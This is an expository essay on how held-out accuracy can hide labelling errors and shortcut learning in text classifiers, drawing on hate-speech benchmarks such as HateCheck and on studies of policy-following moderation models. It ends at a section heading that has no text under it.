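A classifier's held-out accuracy is the share of labels it predicts correctly on examples that weren't used in training. A classifier with high accuracy can still fail in two ways. The labels may not match the concept the developer had in mind, and the classifier may predict them using a rule that no annotator would accept.

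### The part of the error that a test measures

Pick a comment at random. Let f be the classifier's verdict, L the annotators' combined label and C the right answer under the intended concept. If f matches L and L matches C, then f matches C. So whenever f is wrong about the concept, at least one of those matches must have failed, which gives

P(f ≠ C) ≤ P(f ≠ L) + P(L ≠ C)

Users care about the left-hand side. A held-out test estimates only P(f ≠ L), because it compares the classifier's outputs with more labels from the same annotators.

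Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments break a forum's policy. Annotators who have never seen the policy flag 150 comments, of which 60 break it.

| | Breaks the policy | Doesn't break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators flag it | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Annotators let it pass | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A classifier that copies the labels perfectly scores 100 percent on the test. But only 60 of the 150 comments it flags break the policy, so its precision against the policy is 40 percent. It flags 60 of the 100 violations, so its recall is 60 percent. It is wrong about 130 comments, while a program that flagged nothing would be wrong about only 100.

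Suppose another classifier disagrees with the labels on 50 comments and so scores 95 percent. Its errors against the policy fall from 130 to 80 if the annotators were wrong about all 50, and rise to 180 if they were right about all 50, but its test score is the same either way. Errors are more likely to fall when annotators' mistakes are haphazard, because a model can't easily learn to predict them. But if annotators regularly flag swearing that the policy allows, the model will probably learn to flag it too.

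Estimating P(L ≠ C) requires relabeling a sample of comments according to the policy. In this example, a random sample of 200 comments that annotators let pass would contain about nine violations, enough to show that the annotators were missing some. A developer can't do this relabeling without first deciding what C is.

### When people's judgements are the standard

Defenders of intuition can rightly say that, for some claims, C doesn't exist apart from ordinary speakers' judgements. If a forum promises to hide whatever most of its members would call toxic, their opinion is the standard. Even then, P(L ≠ C) isn't automatically zero, because five crowdworkers are not the whole membership and some of them will mislabel items by accident. The argument fails when a law, a platform's rules or a medical fact settles the answer.

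The reply also assumes that people's judgements have a common centre. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical way to check. They adapt a model from survey research that treats every answer as a true value plus error. Annotator i's tendency to give item j the right label on occasion t is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ how hard the item is for everyone, ρᵢ the annotator's lasting habits, and σᵢⱼₜ temporary conditions such as tiredness. Another formula converts the tendency into a probability. If people can hold different but equally defensible views, μⱼ becomes μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the difference between annotator i's reading of the item and the shared one.

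A single set of correct labels is reasonable when most of the disagreement comes from items that everyone finds hard, but it misrepresents some annotators when most of the disagreement comes from differences between them.

Chew and colleagues studied 500 inference items whose four annotators had explained their labels. Two months later, the same four judged all the explained labels without knowing who had written them. When errors were measured against the consensus label, they varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When only labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes counted as errors, the variation was almost entirely between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 between items). Whether errors seemed to come from the items or the annotators therefore depended largely on how an error was defined.

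The researchers conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a shared one, but the rest of their analysis is less clear. Whether one annotator accepted another's label depended almost as much on the item (0.97) as on who was judging (1.08), and a judge who accepts fewer labels may just be stricter. The study also had only four annotators. Chew and colleagues add that two people may consistently agree because they share a rule of thumb, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences.

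### Why agreement doesn't close the gap

Annotators can all agree and still be wrong, yet many teams treat high agreement as evidence that their labels are right. If every annotator in the forum example flagged exactly the same 150 comments, kappa would be 1, but precision against the policy would still be 40 percent.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 papers on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Several interviewees knew that agreement doesn't make labels correct but pursued it anyway because outsiders expected it. Some considered labels valid if a team could build an accurate predictive model from them. If the model is tested only on more labels of the same kind, its accuracy shows only that it rarely disagrees with those labels.

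Pursuing agreement can also make a measurement worse. One interviewee's team, which was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, chose to label longer passages at a time because this produced more agreement. But three references to a woman wanting sex in the same exchange then counted as one, although hearing something repeatedly affects listeners more than hearing it once.

Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources. The examples in the table are invented ones for toxicity.

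| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator doesn't follow the instructions | Someone flags every swear word without reading on | Retrain, give feedback or remove annotators |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the label | Nothing explains how to treat a quoted insult | Improve the instructions or categories |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | "You know what you did", without the rest of the thread | Add context or drop the item |
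| Subjectivity | The label depends on the annotator's values | Patronizing praise | Improve the instructions or categories |
| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator gave the label | A chatbot answers a survey meant for forum members | Remove those annotators |

Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers blamed annotators for low agreement, rejected their work and refused to pay them. That is unfair to the workers, and it doesn't clarify unclear instructions. The table's remedy for subjectivity suits a prescriptive project, but a team collecting descriptive labels would keep the differences between annotators.

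To tell the sources apart, Harvey and colleagues suggest adding a "cannot be labelled" option and asking the same annotators again later. Teams almost never ask again; only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported doing so. One interviewee had not heard of the practice.

### Many rules fit the same labels

A classifier can fail to match a concept even when its training labels match it exactly. Training adjusts a model until it reproduces the labels, and usually many different rules would do that. Suppose every comment mentioning gay people in a training set is an insult. "Flag insults to gay people" and "flag the word 'gay'" then give identical answers on all of those comments. If the test comments come from the same collection, both rules get the same score. The difference appears only with a comment like "I'm gay and I love this song",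 which the second rule wrongly flags. Researchers call a rule like the second one a shortcut.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a language inference program on the crowdworkers' sentences alone. It picked the right one of three labels for 67 percent of test pairs in SNLI, a 2015 corpus, and for about 53 percent in the later MultiNLI dataset. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35 percent.

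The researchers then split the SNLI test set into pairs this program got right (easy) and pairs it got wrong (hard). The best of three full inference models scored 86.5 percent overall, with 93.4 percent on the easy pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. A good part of the overall score therefore came from pairs that didn't require any inference.

Some of the clues seem to have come from the instructions. The example shown to workers turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became strong signs that a sentence followed from its text. So annotators can copy an example's wording as well as learn the concept it illustrates. Filtering the data afterwards doesn't reliably help. If a team deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a clue that the label is one of the other two.

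*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the top signs of a contradiction in SNLI. Its method, which gives less weight to examples that a model can easily label from one sentence alone, improved accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. But a standard SNLI test is a poor way to judge the method, because the test pairs contain the same clues as the training data, and a model can score higher by using them. Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also guess the labels of model-written data from one sentence alone.

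Classifiers can also learn about the annotators. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of examples written by crowdworkers. One of them, OpenBookQA, contains multiple-choice science questions by 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24 percent of the questions. A model could identify that worker's questions quite reliably (F1 of 0.8). Adding each writer's identity to the model's input raised its accuracy in answering the questions from 52.2 to 56.4 percent.

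Geva and colleagues then tested the model on questions by workers whose writing was not in its training set. For five groups of five such workers, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. To check whether some workers wrote harder questions, the researchers moved a few questions by a prolific worker into the training set. Accuracy on that worker's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so much of the drop came from unfamiliar writing. MultiNLI, with 380 workers and over 400,000 examples, showed little of this effect.

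A toxicity classifier can learn the habits of the annotators who did most of the labelling. It can't recognize them by their writing style, because other people wrote the comments, but a random split still puts the same annotators' labels in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on annotators who contributed nothing to the training data. That would expose one person's quirks but not a misunderstanding that everyone on the platform shares.

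### Identity terms and HateCheck

People often mention a group in order to abuse it, so a hate speech classifier can easily learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate. Dixon and colleagues (2018) tested for this by inserting group names into templates to make toxic and harmless sentences. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to 29 tests with 3,728 short cases in total.

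They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff members of organizations that deal with online hate. They defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, and paired hateful cases with harmless ones that were worded similarly. They left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful. Ten trained annotators then checked the cases and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. For these cases the intended concept is explicit and P(L ≠ C) should be close to zero, so a failure is probably the classifier's error rather than a labelling error.

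The researchers tested two copies of the language model BERT, one trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000. On held-back tweets from their own datasets, the models had similar macro-F1 scores, 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful text.) Their accuracy on HateCheck was very uneven:

| Type of case | Example | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
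|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | "I hate immigrants" | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Praise of a group | "I love immigrants" | 21.7% | 52.9% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two Muslims" | 20.6% | 58.7% |
| Hate that the writer negates | "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 26.6% | 32.9% |
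| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick" | 27.7% | 55.4% |

Annotators are unlikely to consider "I love immigrants" hateful, so a shortcut based on group names can explain the second row, but bad labels can't. In the case of the last row, annotators may well have called personal abuse hateful. If they did, the model reproduced their labels accurately, and HateCheck's definition is narrower than theirs.

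Röttger and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rare hateful tweets when training both models, which probably made both flag too much. But only the model trained on fewer tweets failed on most neutral mentions. It also got just 34.9 percent of cases about women right, compared with 69 to 74 percent for each of the other six groups. The models' held-out scores were similar and didn't reflect these differences. Perspective API, which they also tested, had the same trouble with negated and quoted hate.

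Newer language models have overcome much of this. Developers can ask them whether a text is hateful without training them on hate speech labels. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 misclassified only 8 percent of neutral mentions of a group. But it still misclassified 94 percent of the cases that quote hate to condemn it, and two other models misclassified 77 and 85 percent.

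By autumn 2026, even that failure had become less common. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on HateCheck. One of them, MiniMax, still misjudged 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate to condemn it (16 percent). Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1 of 0.976 out of 1 on the whole of HateCheck. They note that models may have seen the test data in training, which is a real possibility since the cases have been public for years.

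Classifiers' weakness on statements about women has lasted longer. Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck templates that differ only in which of seven groups they name. For each template, they compared a model's error for one group with its average error for the other six. If a model missed 10 percent of hateful statements about women and an average of 2 percent of the same statements about the other groups, its excess error for women would be 8 points. The excess for women was 8.3 points for the model Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. All four models tested had scored above 0.95 on HateCheck as a whole, averaging their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases.

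The models also gave reasons for their answers. Hy4's output described "I really can't stand trans people like you" as an attack on a group, but the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. A model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached the answer, but the answers did differ. Supplying HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the excess to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, though neither change was statistically significant.

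Some of the remaining errors are disagreements over what counts as hate speech. All four models gave the wrong answer on 26 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. In 24 of these, the text abused an individual or an unprotected target, as in "You are human garbage", which the models count as hate speech but HateCheck does not. Comparing the four models only with each other would have shown complete agreement on those cases.

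### Moving to another dataset

A developer can also test a classifier on a dataset other people collected and labelled. In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), several hate speech models performed about equally well on any dataset they had been trained on, but none did well on a different one. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. It caught 94 percent of tweets that other annotators had labelled abusive, but the paper concludes that the Wikipedia data is not well suited to detecting sexist or racist tweets. A classifier can apparently learn to recognize open insults very well without learning much about prejudice.

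Paschalides and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 with DistilBERT, a small language model. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on held-back labels from its own training dataset. The table shows its results on other datasets. "Dynamic" is a dataset of texts that annotators wrote to trick classifiers.

| Training data | Score on Dynamic | Score on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| MHS: comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | 0.429 | 0.273 |
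| HateXplain: posts from Twitter and Gab | 0.461 | 0.334 |
| Dynamic | 0.803 | 0.845 |

A program that labeled every HateCheck case hateful would score 0.407, and one that labeled every case harmless would score 0.238. The models trained on ordinary social media posts therefore did worse than a program that labeled everything hateful. The model trained on Dynamic did much better, perhaps because Dynamic, like HateCheck, contains texts written to probe classifiers. Dynamic's annotators also changed existing texts slightly to reverse the correct label, for example by negating a phrase. A model can't learn to label both versions correctly from a group's name alone.

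A drop in score on another dataset doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut. Paschalides and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in their definitions, sources and annotators all at once. For instance, they counted HateXplain's "offensive" posts as non-hateful. A model that learned that distinction perfectly would still score lower on a dataset whose annotators counted milder posts as hateful. *xList-Hate* (2026), which reviews earlier work, attributes poor transfer both to shortcuts and to differences in what the labels mean. HateCheck separates these two causes better than most datasets because nearly everyone agrees on how its cases should be labelled.

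Developers have tried to make classifiers transfer better, but *PersonaHate* (2026) still describes poor transfer as a common failure. It trained models on artificial posts written from the viewpoint of invented people. The models' scores on other datasets were relatively stable, though one model's F1 ranged from 70.9 percent on HateXplain to 89.8 percent on a set of posts written by language models. The higher score may partly reflect the model's training on posts that were also artificial.

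*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained larger models on several datasets with instructions, which handled unfamiliar tasks better than BERT-style models. However, the paper points out a new shortcut. If a dataset always comes with the same guidelines, a model can use them to identify the dataset. It could then reproduce that dataset's labelling patterns without applying the guidelines.

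Training on a dataset's labels remains an effective way to predict more of them. On the MHS comments, Paschalides and colleagues' DistilBERT scored at least 0.80, while GPT-6 Sol, which was given the dataset's definition but not trained on its labels, scored 0.682. On HateCheck, however, DistilBERT scored 0.273 and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976. A developer who looked only at the held-out MHS score would have chosen DistilBERT.

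## Can a written definition capture the judgement people want?

GPT-6 Sol was given the MHS dataset's definition of hate speech, but many of its labels still differed from the dataset's. The model may have misapplied the definition, or the definition may describe the annotators' judgement poorly. People who recommend written definitions need evidence that annotators and models using them produce the labels the writers wanted.

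### Labelling features and judging violations

An obvious way to use a definition is to list the features that break a rule, ask annotators which of them an item has, and work out the violations from the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared this method with asking people directly whether an item breaks the rule. They invented four codes, each with three forbidden features:

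| Code | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Clothes for an office or school | A lot of bare skin; text or pictures; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic; threats; obscene language |

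For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 images or comments and collected 20 labels per item in each condition from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. In total, 3,373 people took part. Some workers answered yes or no to questions about the three features, without seeing the rule. If a worker found any of the features, the researchers recorded a violation. Other workers read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their decision. The labels computed from features are feature labels, and the direct decisions are violation labels. (Balagopalan and colleagues call them "descriptive" and "normative", but their "descriptive" labels are not the personal opinions that Röttger and colleagues mean by the word.)

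The feature labels contained more violations under all four codes, even though both methods should logically give the same result, because an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

The researchers also compared the two sets of 20 labels for each item. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8 percent of meals but only 3.5 percent of comments. Among meals whose feature labels were at least 20 percent split, the figure was 63.3 percent. The 3.5 percent is weak evidence about individual comments, since such a test can flag up to 5 percent of items by chance. The average gap over all 2,000 comments is stronger evidence, though it was small, and comments are the closest of the four to toxicity. The researchers picked items that arguably had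 at least one of the features, so the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary meals or comments.

Computing violations from features can produce many violations even when few workers tick any single feature. Suppose 20 percent of workers would call a dog large, 20 percent badly groomed and 20 percent aggressive, and these answers are independent. Then about 49 percent of workers (1 − 0.8³) will tick at least one feature, though someone looking at the whole dog may see no reason to ban it. This can't fully explain the gap, because the workers who judged violations were also less likely to tick 11 of the 12 individual features.

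Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Telling the feature labellers the purpose of the questions, such as finding meals that are "healthy and wholesome", didn't close the gap. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did having people list the features before judging the violation. The researchers suggest that people judging a violation give the item the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it.

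Models trained on feature labels were also harsher, wrongly flagging violations more often than models trained on violation labels. They were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts, by about as much as if 20 to 40 percent label noise had been added to the training data or 50 to 95 percent of the data had been removed. On comments, switching to violation labels raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1. That comparison is less certain because results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

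### Checklists and rules

These results count against replacing a judgement with a checklist. Wallach and colleagues measure how demeaning a text is by adding up the patterns it contains. A company that removed every text above a certain total would be assuming that people's objections add up in the same way. It could check this by showing a sample of those texts to people who know the policy and asking whether they would remove each one.

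The experiment compared two ways of using the same definition, so its results don't support doing without one. Everyone who judged violations had the written rule in front of them, and no group had to decide whether a dog was "unsuitable" by their own idea of unsuitability.

The loss of accuracy also depends on whose verdict counts as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues tested every model on violation labels, which favours models trained on those labels. That test suits a school that wants to reject the meals people would reject under its policy. A school that wants a strict limit on fried food might consider the workers' leniency a mistake. If a school prefers leniency, it can add a sentence to its written rule telling annotators to allow doubtful cases, which will bring the rule closer to the judgement it wants.

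### Definitions drafted by a language model

Agarwal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model draft definitions of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. Each definition had to consist of patterns with gaps, such as "text that mentions a [target group] and expresses [hate] towards it", and a list of defined options for each gap.

The researchers tried two methods. In one, they gave the model a single prompt containing the format and the criteria for a good definition. In the other, several copies of the model divided the work. One reviewed the literature, others played a panel of experts proposing examples over several rounds, and then one drafted the definition while another criticized it. For comparison, the researchers also put a definition of each concept from an earlier paper into the same format.

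One expert scored the hate definitions and another scored the empathy definitions, from 1 to 5, with 5 the best:

| | Clarity | Ease of measurement | Fine distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, single prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hate, several copies | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hate, earlier paper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empathy, single prompt | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Empathy, several copies | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Empathy, earlier paper | 2 | 2 | 1 |

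All three hate definitions got the lowest score for clarity, including the one people wrote. The model's drafts had basic faults. One defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. Another named several protected characteristics in its general definition of a target group but left some out of the list of options. A definition of emotional support was a search pattern for words such as "listen" and "understand". A computer could apply it easily, but it misses most of what the term means.

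The earlier papers scored low partly because they weren't written for this format. Each score is also one person's opinion, so the table can't show which method is better. It does show that a definition can be long and detailed but still unclear.

Agarwal and colleagues then measured how much the definitions overlapped. They labelled the same texts under two definitions and tested how well the labels from one predicted the labels from the other. For each option in the definition they were predicting, the score is

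R = 1 − CE / H

H is the uncertainty about whether the option applies to a text, and CE is the average uncertainty that remains after a simple statistical model has used the other definition's labels. A score of 1 means that one set of labels fully determines the other, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other. Scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.505 between the hate definitions and from 0.124 to 0.317 between the empathy definitions. Even when the same model wrote two definitions of hate-based rhetoric, labels from one left about half or more of the uncertainty about the other's labels. The scores are for fine distinctions, such as the type of hateful expression, so two definitions could still agree about which texts are hateful overall.

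The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the definitions improve annotators' labels, which is the main claim made for written definitions, or whether developers would find the methods practical. Their results do support using a model's draft as a starting point.

### Revising the guidelines

A team doesn't have to get a definition right at the first attempt, because it can revise the guidelines after a pilot study. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, partly automated this process while building a classifier that applies whatever content policy a user supplies:

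1. They wrote a policy and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning.
2. A tool based on GPT-4 labelled the same texts under both wordings.
3. People reviewed only the texts with conflicting labels and revised the policy to make it clearer.
4. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

Labelling the same cases under two wordings of a definition partly answers the objection that a definition will miss cases its writers hadn't thought of, because conflicting labels reveal some of those cases. But reviewers won't see a case that both wordings miss. If both ban only derogatory terms, both will allow "Another triumph from our resident genius", and the comparison won't reveal that the policy overlooks sarcasm.

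Chakrabarti and colleagues also made the task easier by leaving out criteria that would require annotators to judge whether a claim is true or what its author intended. They acknowledge that highly subjective categories may not reach the required level of agreement. To train their classifier, they only needed a policy to be clear. A moderator also needs it to be wise, and may care a great deal about intentions.

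### Citing the guideline

Annotators with detailed guidelines don't always use them. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024), two annotators used 12 guidelines to label 200 news sentences as subjective or objective. They reported relying more on their own criteria as the work went on and checking the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. Some of their labels were therefore close to labels made without written guidelines, although the annotators may have absorbed them by then.

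Ruggeri and colleagues propose having annotators cite the guidelines that apply to each item instead of choosing a label. The researchers then convert the guidelines into labels. A second pair of annotators used this method on the same sentences:

| | Choosing a label | Citing guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on labels (alpha), first 100 sentences | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Agreement on labels (alpha), next 100 sentences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
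| Average time per 100 sentences | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |

The extra time didn't improve agreement, but it showed why people disagreed. The pair cited different guidelines for 115 sentences but still chose the same label for 66 of them. If the annotators had given only labels, the researchers would have counted those 66 as full agreement. The study had only four annotators, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

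When a classifier cites guidelines, researchers can also check whether it gets the right answer for the right reason. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a classifier to match comments with guidelines on sexism. It identified 788 of 970 sexist comments, but chose the correct guideline for only 365 of them. A test of the labels alone would have counted all 788 as correct.

The method hides the labels from annotators so that they can't pick one and then look for a guideline to justify it. But converting guidelines into labels resembles the step that produced too many violations in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues. They doubt that deciding first and giving reasons afterwards is necessarily a mistake, and note that US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. A team with enough time could ask for both a verdict and a guideline, then review the items where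 the two conflict.

### Rating hate speech on a scale

*Constructing Interval Variables via Faceted Rasch Measurement and Multitask Deep Learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) divided hate speech into ten questions. Crowdworkers rated comments for qualities such as disrespect, insult, humiliation, dehumanization and violence, and a statistical model combined the ratings into a single score. The MHS dataset comes from this project.

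The model belongs to a family that psychologists developed for exams, where some questions are harder than others. For a yes-or-no question, the basic version is

P(yes) = exp(h − d − s) / (1 + exp(h − d − s))

Here h is how hateful the comment is, d is how extreme the question is, and s is how reluctant the annotator is to say yes. If h − d = 1, an annotator with s = 0 will say yes 73 percent of the time, and a more reluctant one with s = 2 will do so 27 percent of the time. The model estimates all three quantities from the full set of answers, so a comment doesn't get a lower score just because it went to reluctant annotators. It also places a question about genocide higher on the scale than one about insults, because far fewer comments get a yes on the genocide question. Adding up the answers would give both questions the same weight.

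This adjusts for how strict annotators are, but it can't resolve disagreements between people who object to different things, as Dina, Eli and Fay do. Using a single score means assuming that all ten questions measure degrees of the same thing. Someone still has to choose a threshold, and annotators still need to understand words such as "dehumanizing" in roughly the same way.

### Classifiers that read a policy

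Newer classifiers can take a written definition directly. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models further trained to detect unsafe content from a set list of harms. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe Llama Guard as adaptable through its prompt and ShieldGemma as limited to predefined policies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two free models that interpret a developer's own policy each time they classify something. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for these models.

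When a classifier is given a written policy to apply, a developer can change what counts as a violation by editing the policy, without collecting new labels, and users can read the policy if the developer publishes it. But the model may have learned its own sense of "hate speech" in training and apply that instead, in which case the written definition would have little effect on its decisions.

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE's training to prevent this. They wrote versions of each policy that ranged from very permissive to very strict, so the same text had different correct labels under different versions. A model can't learn those labels without using the policy. In their own tests, CoPE had an F1 of 91 percent on hate speech, compared with 87 percent for the much larger GPT-4o, and both scored 84 percent on an outside dataset. The policies in the main tests were new to CoPE but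 were variations on ones it had trained on, so the tests don't show how well it would handle a very different policy.

### Changing the policy but not the item

The most direct test is to keep an item the same and switch to a policy that reverses the correct answer. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, did this with 265 images and 28 policies. A policy for medical education might allow nudity, for example, while one for a family service bans it. The researchers report F1 alongside a "policy shift score" out of 100, which gives credit only when a model handles such a reversal correctly:

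| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner, another specialized safety model, had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but hardly ever handled a reversal correctly. An ordinary test score therefore doesn't show whether a model is following the policy. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs of policies that require opposite answers for the same image, a method similar to CoPE's. On policies it wasn't trained on, PolicyShiftGuard still handled reversals better than Gemini, but Gemini had higher overall accuracy (78.3 percent versus 69.9 percent).

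The test covers only images, and its correct answers are a kind of feature label. Three models recorded what each image contained, and a program applied the policies to those records. People who judged the images without seeing those answers agreed with them 88 to 90 percent of the time, so some answers may not match people's verdicts.

### Moderating real posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's categories, with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows F1 for Llama Guard 4 and for Llama 4, the general-purpose model it is based on:

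| Model and policy | Random posts | Posts that Bluesky had labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, its own categories | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard, Bluesky's policy | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.44 | 0.92 |

Bluesky's policy improved Llama Guard's results, but Llama Guard still did worse than Llama 4, which suggests that its safety training made it less able to follow someone else's policy. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so the scores for random posts could change a lot with a new sample. The right-hand column is more reliable because it includes more than 800 harmful posts.

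A safety model built to accept different policies had similar trouble. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that its model generalizes to policies it has not seen. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the model Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34 percent of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general model it is based on.

General-purpose models did better with more detailed instructions. Adding specific rules and exceptions to Bluesky's short category descriptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* similarly found that more detailed definitions tended to improve accuracy, and that mentioning coded language and sarcasm helped models recognize implicit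 hate.

The best model, Gemini 3.5, did about as well with examples as with rules. It scored 0.59 when given ten typical past decisions for each category and ten safe posts instead of the detailed policy. This gives some support to the view that examples can convey a judgement as well as a definition can. But the examples cost 2.7 times as much to process for Gemini, and several other models did worse with them. Users also can't dispute a set of examples as easily as a rule.

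Two models can apply the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to cite the rules in Bluesky's policy behind their decisions. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each disagreement, but their agreement with each other was low (a kappa of 0.27). The policy apparently doesn't settle those cases, but its writers can use the citations to see which rules to clarify.

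### Exceptions and unfamiliar terms

OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the models beat the larger gpt-5-thinking on an internal test with several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the labels under every policy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, set a harder test, in which a model must name every rule that a chatbot conversation breaks. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The simplest has separate rules, the next adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expresses rules of all these kinds in terms for invented concepts, which the policy defines. The table shows how often models named exactly the right set of rules:

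| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Naming the exact set of rules is a strict standard. The hardest policies average 33 rules, and a model that judged each rule correctly 94 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole set right about 13 percent of the time. A moderator who only needs to decide whether to remove something could accept many of these errors.

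gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions far better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context already selected, so its main difficulty was combining the rules. The same help made little difference to GPT-5.5 on the invented concepts. The models seem to rely partly on what they learned about familiar words in training, and to have trouble when a policy gives them only a new definition. These results are from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

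Zhang and colleagues also found that models sometimes matched keywords regardless of context. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes classified a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it.

### When the definition is wrong

Sometimes a model makes errors because it closely follows an incomplete definition. HateCheck's test cases treat immigrants as a protected group, but its written definition lists national and ethnic origin without mentioning immigration status. When Wang and Song added this definition to the prompt, Hy4's excess error for hateful statements about immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. The model missed 13 statements that it had caught without the definition, and its stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the list.

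HateCheck counts these as the model's errors, but someone judging only by the written definition might agree with the model. Adding immigration status to the definition's list could fix this omission. A similar addition wouldn't fix Hy4's errors on statements about women, because the definition already includes sex.

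## Perspective API: a toxicity classifier used as the definition of toxicity

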